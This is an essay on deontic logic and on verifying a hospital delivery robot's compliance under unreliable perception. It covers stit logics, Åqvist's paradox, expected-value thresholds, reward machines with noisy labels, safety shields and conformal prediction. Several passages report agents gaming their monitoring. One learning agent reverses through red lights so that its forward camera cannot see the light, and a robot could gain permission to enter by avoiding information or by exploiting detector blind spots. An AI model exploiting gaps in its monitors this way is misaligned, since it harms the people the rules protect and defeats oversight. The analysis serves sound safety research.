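Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan's *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* begins with a doctor, Uma, who doesn't know that her neighbour Sam is ill. She therefore has no obligation to treat him until his daughter tells her. As in Horty's stit logic, every history (a complete course of events) has a value. An action is good if every best continuation of what has happened so far includes it. An agent has a knowledge-based obligation to perform an action if the agent knows that the action is good, meaning it is good in every history compatible with what the agent has observed.

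An obligation of this kind can't disappear when the agent learns more, because knowledge is never false. But Uma may be about to give a patient the usual drug when a nurse tells her that the patient is allergic to it, and her obligation to give it should then end. To allow for this, Pacuit and colleagues define a default obligation, which requires only that the action be good in the most plausible histories compatible with the agent's observations. Uma has a default obligation to give the usual drug until the nurse speaks.

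A robot with a fallible detector needs default obligations, because it never has knowledge in this sense. After an alarm, there is still a 30% chance that no treatment is under way, so staying out is good in only some of the histories compatible with the alarm. If R1 were a knowledge-based obligation, it would therefore never apply.

Horty devised three puzzles that show why simply adding knowledge to a logic of obligation causes trouble. Somebody hides a coin under a hand, and an agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. As Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, present them, the puzzles differ only in the payoffs:

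| Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | Unwanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €0 | €5 | The agent knows that it ought to bet |
| €10 | €0 | €10 | The agent doesn't know that it ought not to bet |
| €10 | €0 | €0 | The agent knows that it ought to win, but can't knowingly do so |

These results arise because the logic first finds the best action for each position of the coin and then evaluates what the agent knows about those actions. In the first puzzle, the best action is a bet whichever way up the coin is, so the agent knows that it ought to bet. The argument that the rescuers ought to block a shaft has the same form.

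Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use separate operators for the objective and the subjective ought. The subjective one compares actions across the situations that the agent can't tell apart. An action is ruled out if another is at least as good in all of them and better in some. The agent subjectively ought to do whatever the remaining actions have in common. In the first puzzle, no action is ruled out, so the agent may bet or not. In the second, it ought not to bet. In the third, it ought to bet but has no subjective duty to win.

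This definition doesn't solve the miners puzzle. Blocking A is better than blocking neither if the miners are in A, so it remains acceptable, and the rescuers have no duty to leave both shafts open. Blocking A would remain acceptable even if the miners were almost certainly in B, because the definition doesn't use probabilities.

### Degrees of guilt

Criminal law distinguishes what someone did from what they knew. In *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, Broersen (2009) uses a stit logic with a knowledge operator to express several legal standards of guilt as conditions for a violation. The table applies three of them to the constructed robot, which must ensure that it disturbs no patient and enters a room whenever the detector reports that it is clear.

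| Standard | The agent violates its duty if | Violations in the robot's 730 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | it fails to bring about the required result | 10 |
| Recklessness | it fails to bring the result about knowingly | 730 |
| Knowing violation | it knowingly brings about the opposite | 0 |

Under the second standard, every entry is reckless because the robot is never certain that a room is free. Under the third, the robot could ignore every alarm and still be innocent. Conditions that mention knowledge are useful for people who can be practically certain of what they are doing, but they are either far too strict or far too lax for a detector that gives probabilities.

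Negligence may be a better model. A negligent person didn't know but should have, because a reasonable person would have noticed. Broersen gives negligence the same formula as strict liability, since the agent's actual knowledge makes no difference in either case. A hospital applying this standard to robots would have to replace the reasonable person with something testable, such as an approved detector's performance on the same images.

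### Åqvist's paradox

If an agent's duties depend on what it knows, it is natural to add that it ought to know certain things. Lennart Åqvist showed in 1967 that this is surprisingly hard to write down. Let r stand for "there is a robbery at the bank" and Kr for "the guard knows that there is a robbery". The derivation, which follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation*, is short:

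1. r
2. OKr, because the guard ought to know about the robbery.
3. O¬r, because there ought not to be a robbery.
4. Kr → r, because nobody can know something false.
5. Or, from 2 and 4 by the inheritance rule.
6. ¬O¬r, from 5 by axiom D, which contradicts 3.

According to line 5, there ought to be a robbery. In the hospital, "the robot ought to know that a treatment is under way" would similarly imply that a treatment ought to be under way.

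Li's *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics* builds on Risto Hilpinen's idea that knowledge consists of a belief and the fact that makes it true, and that only the belief falls under the "ought". Li's formula for OKr therefore means that there actually is a robbery and that, in every ideal world, the guard believes there is one. This stops the derivation at line 5. But there is no robbery in the ideal worlds, so the guard in them falsely believes there is one, which is a strange ideal.

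Broersen avoids the paradox by applying obligations only to actions. If the guard ought to knowingly lock the vault, it correctly follows that he ought to lock it. The robot's rule can also be a duty to act, such as "Take a reading from the doorway before entering", which the robot can do whether or not anyone is treating a patient.

### Why fallible belief makes a duty to look necessary

Replacing knowledge with belief also stops Åqvist's derivation, because a belief can be false, so line 4 no longer holds. "The robot ought to believe that a treatment is under way" doesn't imply that a treatment ought to be under way. But a robot that always believed a treatment was under way would comply with every duty of this kind and never deliver anything.

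R1 itself carries the opposite risk. On the belief reading, the robot is permitted to enter whenever its detector has not reported a treatment, so a robot with a covered camera is permitted to enter every room. A learning agent with an incentive to deliver quickly could discover this, just as it could learn to approach along the wall where the detector tends to fail. Unless the hospital adds a duty to look, the robot can gain permission to enter by avoiding information.

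Pacuit and colleagues recognise the problem in an example where a hospital patient has a heart attack. The hospital can't plead ignorance, as Uma could about her neighbour, because it is obliged to be aware of its patients' condition at all times. They place this case outside their formal definition and say that the hospital must set up procedures to ensure that somebody always knows whom to treat. For the robot, such procedures would include cleaning the camera, testing the detector and refusing entry when there is no recent reading.

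An agent sometimes doesn't need to check a fact before acting. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* formulates the rule that if you ought to do A given C, and also given not-C, you ought to do A "without examining C". For example, a robot that must stay out of an isolation room whether or not a treatment is under way doesn't need to check for one. The miners example shows that A has to be a specific action for this rule to work. "Block a shaft" is right in both cases, but it covers two actions, and choosing between them requires knowing which shaft the miners are in.

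### Logics that use probability

A default obligation depends on which histories are most plausible, so it treats a 1% chance of a treatment like a 40% chance. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, therefore add probabilities. The expected value of an action a is

EU(a) = the sum, over every history h that a might lead to, of P(h) × Value(h)

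where P(h) is the probability that the agent assigns to h given its information. An agent doxastically ought to see to it that φ if every action with the highest expected value results in φ in all the situations that the agent can't tell apart. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".)

Their example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient who needs urgent surgery had a full meal an hour before arriving at the hospital, but the chart wrongly suggests an empty stomach. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. Given the facts, she ought to have withheld it. Under the subjective ought of their earlier logic, she had no duty either way, because giving the anaesthetic was better if the stomach was empty and worse if it was full. Under the doxastic ought, she ought to have given it, because an empty stomach seemed much more likely. Together, these judgments explain why people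 would excuse her even though she caused the death.

However, the verdict depends heavily on the values. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assign 1 to a patient who is ready for surgery, 0 to one who gets no anaesthetic, and −1 to a death. If p is the probability that the patient has eaten, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is above 0 whenever p is below a half. An anaesthetist who thought there was a 40% chance of killing the patient would therefore have a duty to go ahead. A real hospital would have to give death a far lower value.

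Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, presents the Deontic Action Model Logic, in which an agent simulates each of its available actions before choosing. The formula O(a|φ) is true if two conditions hold:

- The agent can perform a, and φ is true afterwards.
- The average value of the worlds that the agent considers possible after a is at least as high as for any alternative.

In the miners case, blocking either shaft saves an average of (10 + 0)/2 = 5 lives and blocking neither saves 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If two actions tie for the highest average, each is obligatory, even if the agent can do only one. In the logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, neither is obligatory.

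Cignarale also derives a duty to inform. Alice can give a patient one drug that nearly always works but is useless for anyone with a certain allergy, or a second drug that works 40% of the time for everybody. She doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an average value of 50 and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Alice also knew, she ought to give the second drug, so Bethany ought to tell her.

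The average treats all possible worlds as equally likely, and Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work. Equal weighting would make the robot's detector useless unless its readings were infallible. A treatment is still possible after a clear reading, so the logic would give it a 50% chance and the robot would stay out of every room. Of the two logics, only the doxastic one can use a reading that makes a treatment less likely without ruling it out.

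### The robot's threshold

To apply expected value to the constructed robot, suppose that wrongly entering a room carries a loss of 100, waiting a loss of 2, and entering a free room no loss. If p is the probability of a treatment, entering has an expected loss of 100p. The robot should enter if 100p is less than 2, or p is below 2%.

The detector misses a treatment in 1% of all rooms (5% of 20%) and reports 73% of rooms as clear, so the probability of a treatment after a clear reading is 1/73, or about 1.4%. It correctly reports a treatment in 19% of rooms and raises an alarm, true or false, in 27%, so the probability of a treatment after an alarm is 19/27, or about 70%.

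| Reading | Probability of treatment | Expected cost of entering | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.4% | 1.4 | 2 | Enter |
| Alarm | 70% | 70 | 2 | Wait |
| None | 20% | 20 | 2 | Wait |

The first two decisions are the same as on the belief reading, but the third is different. A robot with a covered camera can only use the overall frequency of treatments, and 20% is far above the limit, so on this ward the risk reading gives it no reason to avoid looking. On a night ward where only 1% of rooms have a treatment under way, however, the robot could enter without looking, so the hospital still needs a separate duty to look. In busy periods, when more than about 27% of rooms have a treatment under way, even a clear camera reading leaves the probability above 2%, and the robot has to wait.

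### Whether a prohibition becomes a price

One objection to this calculation is that it stops treating R1 as a prohibition, since the robot may disturb a patient whenever the expected benefit is large enough. If a manager decides that late parcels are a serious problem and raises the penalty for waiting from 2 to 80, the threshold rises to 80% and the robot enters during alarms, even though nobody has edited R1. A high penalty for waiting is appropriate for an emergency drug, where R3 permits entry anyway. The calculation would make the same exception for parcels, although no rule allows it.

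Weighted norms have the same problem. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) defines a task in which an agent minimises the total weight of the norms it violates, judged either by its beliefs or by the facts. The paper gives conditions under which the two versions agree. But whenever weights are summed, enough violations of minor norms can outweigh one violation of an important norm.

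One reply is to set the limit on risk separately from the benefits. If R1 forbids entry whenever the probability of a treatment is above 2%, the rule stays the same however bad it is to wait. The hospital may still weigh the harm of waiting when it chooses the limit, but it makes that choice once and in public. It has to know how low the detector can bring the probability, since under a 1% limit a single clear reading would never be enough for the robot to enter. A limit on each entry also doesn't limit how many patients the robot will disturb over a year.

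Lexical priority, the strict ranking that kept the self-driving car in the garage, is a more drastic reply. It would make the robot always wait, because waiting carries no risk of disturbing a patient, while entering after a clear reading carries a 1.4% risk. To let the robot enter, the ranking would have to tolerate some small risk, and setting that tolerance means choosing another threshold.

A duty to gather information often makes the trade-off less severe. Suppose the robot can ask a nurse, whose answer is always right. After a clear reading, entering has an expected loss of 1.37. If the robot asks first, it has to wait only in the 1.4% of cases with a treatment, for an average loss of 0.03, so asking is worth up to 1.34. After an alarm, the robot would otherwise wait, at a loss of 2. Asking reduces this to an average of 1.41, so it is worth only up to 0.59. The robot has more reason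 to check a clear reading than an alarm because a wrongful entry does much more harm than an unnecessary wait. This duty doesn't fully answer the objection, because the calculation also weighs the burden of asking against its benefit. The hospital can avoid that by requiring a second check before every entry, however great the burden.

These replies work best together. The hospital can use the fact reading to count disturbed patients and judge the whole system, and give the robot's planner a fixed limit on risk and a duty to look. But if R2 applies only after a violation, and the planner's limit defines violations, a robot that entered after a clear reading has violated nothing, so R2 doesn't require it to leave when it finds a nurse at the bedside. R2 should instead apply as soon as the robot detects a treatment in the room and has no emergency drug on board, whether or not it was wrong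 to enter.

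## Calculating how detector errors affect compliance

Suppose the robot in the example arrives at 200 rooms a day, never carrying an emergency drug, and enters every room that its detector reports as clear. If a treatment is under way in 40 of the rooms and the detector misses 5% of treatments, the robot wrongly enters two rooms a day on average and disturbs about 730 patients a year. If the misses are independent, only about 13% of days pass without a wrongful entry. Yet the robot's log contains no violations, and the model checker's proof that it never enters when the detector reports a treatment is still correct.

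A rule with more predicates is exposed to more detector errors. If a rule uses twenty predicates, each with a detector that is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all twenty labels are right 0.99^20, or about 82%, of the time. This falls to 80% if no two detectors ever err together, and rises to 99% if they always err together, perhaps because they share a dirty lens.

The form of a rule determines which detector errors change the verdict. Joining conditions with "and" makes a prohibition easier to miss. If treatment means staff touching a patient, and two independent detectors each detect one of these conditions 95% of the time, the robot recognises only about 90% of treatments. A rule that joins conditions with "or" produces more false alarms. If the robot must stay out during treatment, isolation or cleaning, and the detector for each independently raises a false alarm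 in 10% of rooms, the robot will avoid about 27% of the rooms it may enter.

### Tracking a rule's state with unreliable labels

One wrong label can have a lasting effect on the automaton that records whether the robot owes an alert. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study how an agent should keep such a record when the labels may be wrong. A reward machine is an automaton that reads labels and gives a reward or penalty at each transition, much as a restraining bolt does. Their "noisy" version has four parts:

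- an environment that the agent may see only in part,
- a reward machine,
- the true labelling function, which the agent can't access,
- a detector, which estimates labels or other useful features from everything the agent has observed so far.

The agent receives the true rewards during training but not afterwards.

They prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent can't see directly. The hidden state is a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the reward machine. The agent therefore needs the probability of each u given its observations. They also prove that the choice of detector has no effect on the best possible behaviour, because the detector computes its output from observations the agent already has. An ideal learner could therefore do without the detector, but real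 learners can't. In the experiments, agents that had to learn from their raw history, without the reward machine's structure, made little progress.

Li and colleagues compare three ways to track u:

- **Naive tracking** treats the detector's best guess as true and moves the machine accordingly.
- **Independent belief updating** keeps a probability for each state of the machine. At each step it considers every previous state u′ and every combination of labels σ, and adds up the cases that lead to u: new belief(u) = the sum of old belief(u′) × P(σ) over all pairs for which σ moves the machine from u′ to u.
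- **Temporal dependency modelling** trains a network to estimate the probability of each machine state directly from the whole history.

Independent updating fails when the detector repeats its mistakes. In one example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. It believes that a certain square has gold with probability 0.3. If it treats each dig as independent, its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig, which is correct, but 0.51 after two and 1 − 0.7^k after k, which passes 97% at the tenth. The square either has gold or doesn't, so the correct probability remains 0.3 however often the robot digs. The robot could count only its first dig in each square. That works on a small grid but not with camera images, where no two views are exactly the same.

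They call a method consistent if some ideal detector would make its beliefs exactly right for every history:

| Method | What the detector must supply | Agent sees the whole state | Agent sees part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive tracking | One set of labels | Consistent | Not consistent |
| Independent updating | A probability for each set of labels | Consistent | Not consistent |
| Temporal dependency modelling | A probability for each machine state | Consistent | Consistent |

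Naive tracking fails because it can't represent a belief of 50%. Independent updating fails because the machine has no transition from "happened" back to "not happened". If an ambiguous first observation makes it 50% likely that an event has happened, and a second observation shows that it never did, the belief still can't fall below 50%, whatever the detector reports. The positive result for temporal dependency modelling is modest, since its ideal detector is defined as one that outputs the right answer. The negative results matter more because they hold even for a perfect detector.

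### The agent that reversed through red lights

In one test environment, the agent must drive through an intersection with a traffic light to collect a package and then return home. Its only camera faces forward, so it can't see the light if it crosses in reverse. The light is red less than half the time, so when the agent crosses in reverse, the naive tracker's best guess is always that it hasn't run a red light. With this tracker, the agent learned to reverse through the intersection, even when the light was red. With either of the other methods, it faced the light and waited for green.

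In the constructed hospital example, the robot learned to approach along the wall because the detector also determined its penalties. This doesn't explain the driving agent's behavior, because its training rewards came from the true labels. However, the agent received the penalty for running a red light only when it got home, and by then its own record contained nothing that could explain the penalty. Accurate penalties may therefore not be enough if the agent's memory of its violations is wrong.

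Independent updating failed in a different environment, where a cleaning robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done at the start, but the robot can't check from outside the kitchen. With independent updating, its belief that a given chore is done rises as 1 − (2/3)^t, which is above 98% after ten steps. The robot wandered outside the kitchen and never cleaned anything. Naive tracking worked well here because the robot's best guess was that the chores were not done, so it went in to do them.

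Temporal dependency modelling did well in every environment, and Li and colleagues report that it performed nearly as well as an agent with access to the true labels. But it needs a network trained to predict the true state of the particular reward machine. In the three larger environments, they collected 2,000 episodes of this training data. They warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn, and violations are likely to be among them. An off-the-shelf model avoids the labelling work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was nearly as good as a purpose-trained detector at identifying the colour of the light. However, it outputs labels rather than machine states, so an engineer must still use naive tracking or independent updating to estimate the state.

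### Learning a task's structure from noisy labels

Li and colleagues give the agent its reward machine, whereas Parac and colleagues have the agent learn it too. Their method turns each noisy record of an episode into ten definite ones by drawing every label at random according to its probability. A logic-based learning program then searches for a simple machine that fits most of the records, ignoring rare ones that are probably errors. If the machine's beliefs at the end of episodes differ too much from what happened, the program learns a new machine. The agent tracks its progress by independent updating.

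The experiments used sensors with "confidence" levels of 100%, 90% and 80%, where confidence is the share of a sensor's detections that are real. Even 80% confidence requires an accurate sensor, because coffee machines are so rare on the grid that sensitivity and specificity must both be about 99.5%. The constructed robot's alarms are right only 70% of the time.

In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first event or events in each task were noisy. At every noise level, the agents fetched coffee, or coffee and mail, about as well as agents with a handcrafted machine. They also learned to touch moving coloured balls in a set order. They could visit four places in order at 90% but did worse at 80%. A method that ignored noise when learning the machine did well on most tasks with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones.

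At 80% confidence, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, less well on four and very badly on five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without an error falls exponentially with its length. They also tried replacing probabilities with a fixed cut-off. The agent learned the coffee task with a cut-off of 70% but learned nothing with one of 90%, because no event's probability reached 90% and the agent treated every detection as false.

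When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handcrafted one. At each step, the handcrafted machine had a small chance of wrongly registering that the task was over, and these chances added up, so episodes ended early. In the most realistic test, trained classifiers supplied the labels, and agents with either kind of machine fell short of their best performance. The classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.95 for the mail to 0.59 for the decorations, which the agent must avoid.

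Independent updating also causes the digging problem. When an agent stands still beside a coffee machine and its sensor keeps firing, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this but say it made little difference in their experiments. It could matter more for a delivery robot that waits outside a door and reads the same scene a hundred times.

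Both approaches need some information that is known to be correct. Temporal dependency modelling needs the true machine states during training, while Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. They suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. In the hospital, somebody would have to tell the robot at the end of each trip whether it had disturbed a patient.

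### When a robot doesn't notice its own violation

R2 works only if the robot notices the treatment after entering. Suppose the robot takes a second reading there. If the errors of the two readings are independent, the detector misses both times in 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of treatments. If the detector always repeats its first mistake, it misses both times in 5% of treatments, and R2 never has any effect.

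Independent errors also cause false alerts. On an average day the robot enters 144 rooms that really are free, and inside these a second reading with independent errors raises a false alarm 10% of the time. For the constructed robot's 200 rooms, the daily averages are:

| | Independent errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful entries | 2 | 2 |
| Wrongful entries that the robot notices | 1.9 | 0 |
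| Wrongful entries that it never notices | 0.1 | 2 |
| False alerts to nurses | 14.4 | 0 |

If errors are independent, about 88% of the alerts are false, and nurses would soon ignore them. The hospital could split R2 in two, so that the robot leaves at the first alarm, since leaving unnecessarily does little harm, but alerts a nurse only after a further check.

Real detectors lie somewhere between the two columns, because sensor noise may disappear in the next image but a curtain will still be there. Engineers need to measure the chance that the detector misses a treatment from inside the room, given that it missed the same treatment from the doorway. If that chance is 50%, the robot fails to notice 2.5% of treatments. Engineers can't calculate this chance from the detector's overall accuracy, so they have to test the detector on pairs of images of the same room.

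The tracking methods would handle R2 differently. After a clear reading, a naive tracker records that the robot owes no alert, ignoring the 1.4% probability that the reading was wrong. Independent updating starts with that probability and counts each further reading as a new chance of a violation. If the robot takes 50 clear readings in the same room at 1.4% each, it will assign a probability of about 50% to owing an alert, even if the room is free. Temporal dependency modelling could learn to avoid both errors, but only from records of wrongful entries that the robot failed to detect, so people would have to supply them.

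A pressure sensor in the bed or a button on the robot that a nurse can press would help, because a curtain doesn't affect either one. A second camera of the same kind in the same position won't help much. An audit also needs an independent source of information. If inspectors check only the robot's alarms, they will never find the two wrongful entries a day, because those all follow clear readings.

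### Probabilistic logic shields

Researchers have several ways to put a limit on the damage from detector errors, and the limits apply to different things. A probabilistic logic shield works on one action at a time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), a neural network supplies probabilities for facts, such as 0.8 for "there is an obstacle in front". A logic program then computes P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield changes the agent's policy π in proportion:

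π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the actions the agent would otherwise choose.

Suppose the robot in the constructed example would enter 90% of the time and wait 10%. After an alarm, entering is 30% likely to be safe and waiting is always safe. The shield lowers the chance of entry only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.1), or about 73%. If the robot would always enter, the shield makes no difference, since it can only shift weight between actions that the policy already uses. Such shields are more useful in training, where a learning algorithm can adjust the policy with the shield in place, but they don't replace the planner's fixed limit on risk.

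The probability of safety is also only as accurate as its inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) says this probability is relative to the program's rules and the state description, and that looking several steps ahead is possible but may be cumbersome to specify exactly. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that one learning method with such a shield converges, but the proof assumes perfect sensors. Under that assumption, P(safe | s, a) is always 0 or 1, so the shield is no longer probabilistic.

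### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how accurate a detector must be for the controller to remain safe. Angello Astorga, Chiao Hsieh, P. Madhusudan and Sayan Mitra developed this approach in 2023. A verifier proves that the controller is safe with any detector that meets the contract, and engineers test how often the real detector meets it.

The proof of R1 assumed □(treatment → detected), a contract that the constructed detector breaks in 5% of treatments. The hospital could try a weaker contract, such as "in any ten readings from the doorway, the detector reports a treatment at least once if there is one". If the robot takes ten readings and enters only when all ten are clear, it obeys R1 for as long as the detector meets this contract. If the detector's errors were independent, it would almost never break the contract, but false alarms would keep the robot out of 65%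 of free rooms. If a drawn curtain hides a treatment, all ten readings miss it, which breaks the contract, and the proof no longer guarantees that the robot obeys R1.

### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Conformal prediction makes a detector return a set of possible answers instead of one. An engineer runs the detector on labelled images that it hasn't trained on, and chooses a cut-off so that the set contains the true answer in, say, 95% of cases. For the robot, the set is {treatment}, {clear} or {treatment, clear}. The set with both answers gives the "undecided" report that rules with a default prohibition need. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to build a shield that allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

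The 95% is an average over all rooms. With 80% of rooms free, a detector meets it exactly if its sets contain the truth in 99% of free rooms and 79% of rooms with a treatment (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%). But it would then leave "treatment" out of the set in 21% of treatments. For R1, the hospital should therefore calibrate separately on rooms with treatments.

The guarantee also assumes that calibration data and future data are exchangeable, which roughly means that nothing distinguishes the new cases from the old ones. The shield can undermine this assumption because it changes where the agent goes and therefore what it sees. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on data that didn't come from a shielded agent, so they describe the safety of each action as a property they would like to guarantee. They propose to collect new data with the shield running, recalibrate and repeat, but leave this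 to future work.

They do prove a limit for whole runs, but only for an agent with perfect perception. If each allowed action carries a risk of at most λ, the agent starts in a safe state and the shield always leaves it at least one action, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n

This limit weakens quickly. After 30 steps, it is 96% with λ = 10%, the strictest setting in the experiments, and still 26% with λ = 1%. Other researchers have derived conformal bounds that hold over a whole sequence of readings.

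### Verifying the controller and the detector together

For an agent with imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues turn to model checking. Their example is a plane that must follow the centre line of a taxiway, which they simulate with a small wheeled robot. They divide its possible positions and headings into 15 states and train a network to recognise these from camera images. The verification has three steps:

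1. Test the network and record, for each true state, how often it returns each set of estimates.
2. Replace the camera and the network in the model with these frequencies.
3. Use the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway, or turns too far, within 30 steps.

The calculation gives a probability for a whole run, which is what a hospital would want to know about R1. PRISM took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds for 30 steps.

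The conformal shield generally made failures less likely than a shield that relied on the network's single best guess. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures further, partly because the plane often got stuck when the network returned so many possible states that no action was acceptable in all of them. At 95%, the plane got stuck less often, and it completed more runs than with the single-guess shield. A hospital robot can usually wait when it is stuck, but a taxiing plane needs a fallback, which the study doesn't include.

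The frequencies in step 1 are estimates. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace each one with a confidence interval. After every reading, their shield calculates the range of beliefs that the intervals allow. It permits an action only if, for every belief in that range, the probability that the action is acceptable is at least a chosen threshold β. In a two-state example, the agent starts between 40% and 60% sure that it is in state 1. A reading that favours state 1 raises this range to between 54% and 87%. An action that is safe only in state 1 is then permitted if β is 50% but not if β is 60%.

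Intervals show how much testing a detector needs. Suppose the hospital tests the constructed detector on 100 treatments and it misses 5. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. At 11.3%, the probability of a treatment after a clear reading is about 3%, which is above the robot's 2% limit, so the robot has to wait outside every room. If the hospital tests 1,000 treatments and the detector misses 50, the upper end falls to about 6.5%. The probability after a clear reading is then at most 1.8%, and the robot may enter. (This calculation takes the 90% specificity as known.)

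Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the true error rates lie inside the intervals, every action the shield permits is acceptable with probability at least β. The engineer chooses the confidence level of the intervals. Because the intervals describe errors in each state separately, the guarantee still holds if the agent starts visiting different states, unlike that of ordinary conformal prediction. It no longer holds if the error rates move outside the intervals after deployment, and it requires exact knowledge of how actions change the state. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest of their four test problems, and a faster version that samples beliefs lacks the guarantee.

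Both forms of verification assume that, given the current state, each reading is independent of the others. If "treatment" is the only relevant feature of the state, a model of the hospital robot will predict that the robot misses 0.25% of treatments, even if a curtain makes the true figure 5%. Modelers can correct this by adding "curtain drawn" to the state and measuring the error rates separately with curtains open and drawn, but this method only works for causes of error that somebody has thought of.

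### From one entry to a year of entries

The guarantees differ in what they cover and in what has to be true for them to hold:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic shield | Each step | The network's probabilities are right |
| Perception contract | Each run, with certainty | The detector never breaks the contract |
| Conformal prediction | The average over many readings | New data resembles the calibration data |
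| Scarbro and colleagues' formula | Each run | Perception is perfect |
| Model checking with measured error rates | Each run | The rates are right and errors don't persist |
| Interval shield | Each action | The true rates lie inside the intervals and errors don't persist |

An engineer can convert a limit on the chance of a violation per entry into a limit on the average number of violations per year without assuming that errors are independent, because averages add up even when the errors are related. The robot in the constructed example makes 146 entries a day, each with a 1 in 73 chance of disturbing a patient, which gives the average of two wrongful entries a day. Repeated errors don't change that average, but they cluster the violations, so one badly placed curtain may cause a week's worth of them.

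The robot makes roughly 53,000 entries a year, so if the hospital will accept only one wrongful entry a year, the chance that any given entry is wrongful has to fall from 1 in 73 to about 1 in 53,000. The detector could then miss only about one treatment in 15,000, instead of one in 20. A second source of evidence, such as the bed sensor, could provide part of this improvement. The hospital would have to test the detector and the bed sensor together in the same rooms, because separate tests can't measure how often both fail at once.

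## Keeping a rule's meaning when the world model changes

Suppose the hospital hangs thicker curtains round the beds after testing the example robot's detector, so that the detector misses 10% of treatments instead of 5%. It now wrongly reports 2% of all rooms as clear (10% of the 20% with a treatment under way) and correctly reports another 72% as clear. The probability of a treatment after a clear reading is 2/74, or 2.7%. This is above the robot's 2% limit, so entry after a clear reading is now forbidden, although nobody has changed a rule. But the robot's software still uses the old miss rate and calculates 1.4%, so the robot enters and disturbs four patients a day instead of two.

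### Noticing that conditions have changed

This change barely shows in the robot's readings. Clear readings rise from 146 to 148 a day, but chance moves that number by about six from one day to the next. A bigger change in the readings could have more than one cause. If alarms rose from 54 to 71 a day, the ward might have more treatments or the detector might be raising more false alarms.

Someone therefore has to check the readings against what is actually happening in the rooms, and the choice of rooms matters. Inspectors who visited 100 rooms after clear readings would expect to find 1.4 treatments before the new curtains and 2.7 afterwards, a difference too small to notice. If they instead checked the detector's readings for 300 known treatments, they would expect 15 misses before the new curtains and 30 afterwards.

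The hospital's earlier test of 1,000 treatments put the miss rate at 6.5% at most, but that limit applies only to rooms like those tested. It accounts for chance in the choice of rooms but not for new curtains, so a larger test beforehand would not have helped. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. Once human drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the safety record would then no longer predict much.

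### Safety filters inside a world model

A robot that plans ahead also has to judge situations that exist only as predictions in its world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, do this with a latent safety filter. A latent is the list of numbers with which a world model represents a situation. They wanted to prevent accidents that are easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The method has four steps:

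1. Train a world model on recordings of the robot. One part, the encoder, turns camera images into a latent z. Another part predicts the next latent z′ from z and an action a.
2. Label the recorded images as failures or not, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
3. Work out from which states the robot can no longer avoid a failure, using V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}.
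4. While the robot runs, predict the result of each action it is about to take. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, let the action through. Otherwise replace it with the action that has the highest V.

V(z) is the worst value of ℓ that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose ℓ is +1 in the hospital corridor and −1 in a room with a treatment under way, and the constructed robot is rolling towards the door too fast to stop. It is still in the corridor, but every action takes it inside, so V = min{+1, −1} = −1. The robot can no longer obey R1, but it has not broken the rule yet, so a program that checked only the current labels would find nothing wrong.

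Latents are too large for an exact calculation, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In a simple driving simulation, where they could calculate the right answer, their filter kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting positions, compared with 246 for a filter that had access to the car's true position. In another simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

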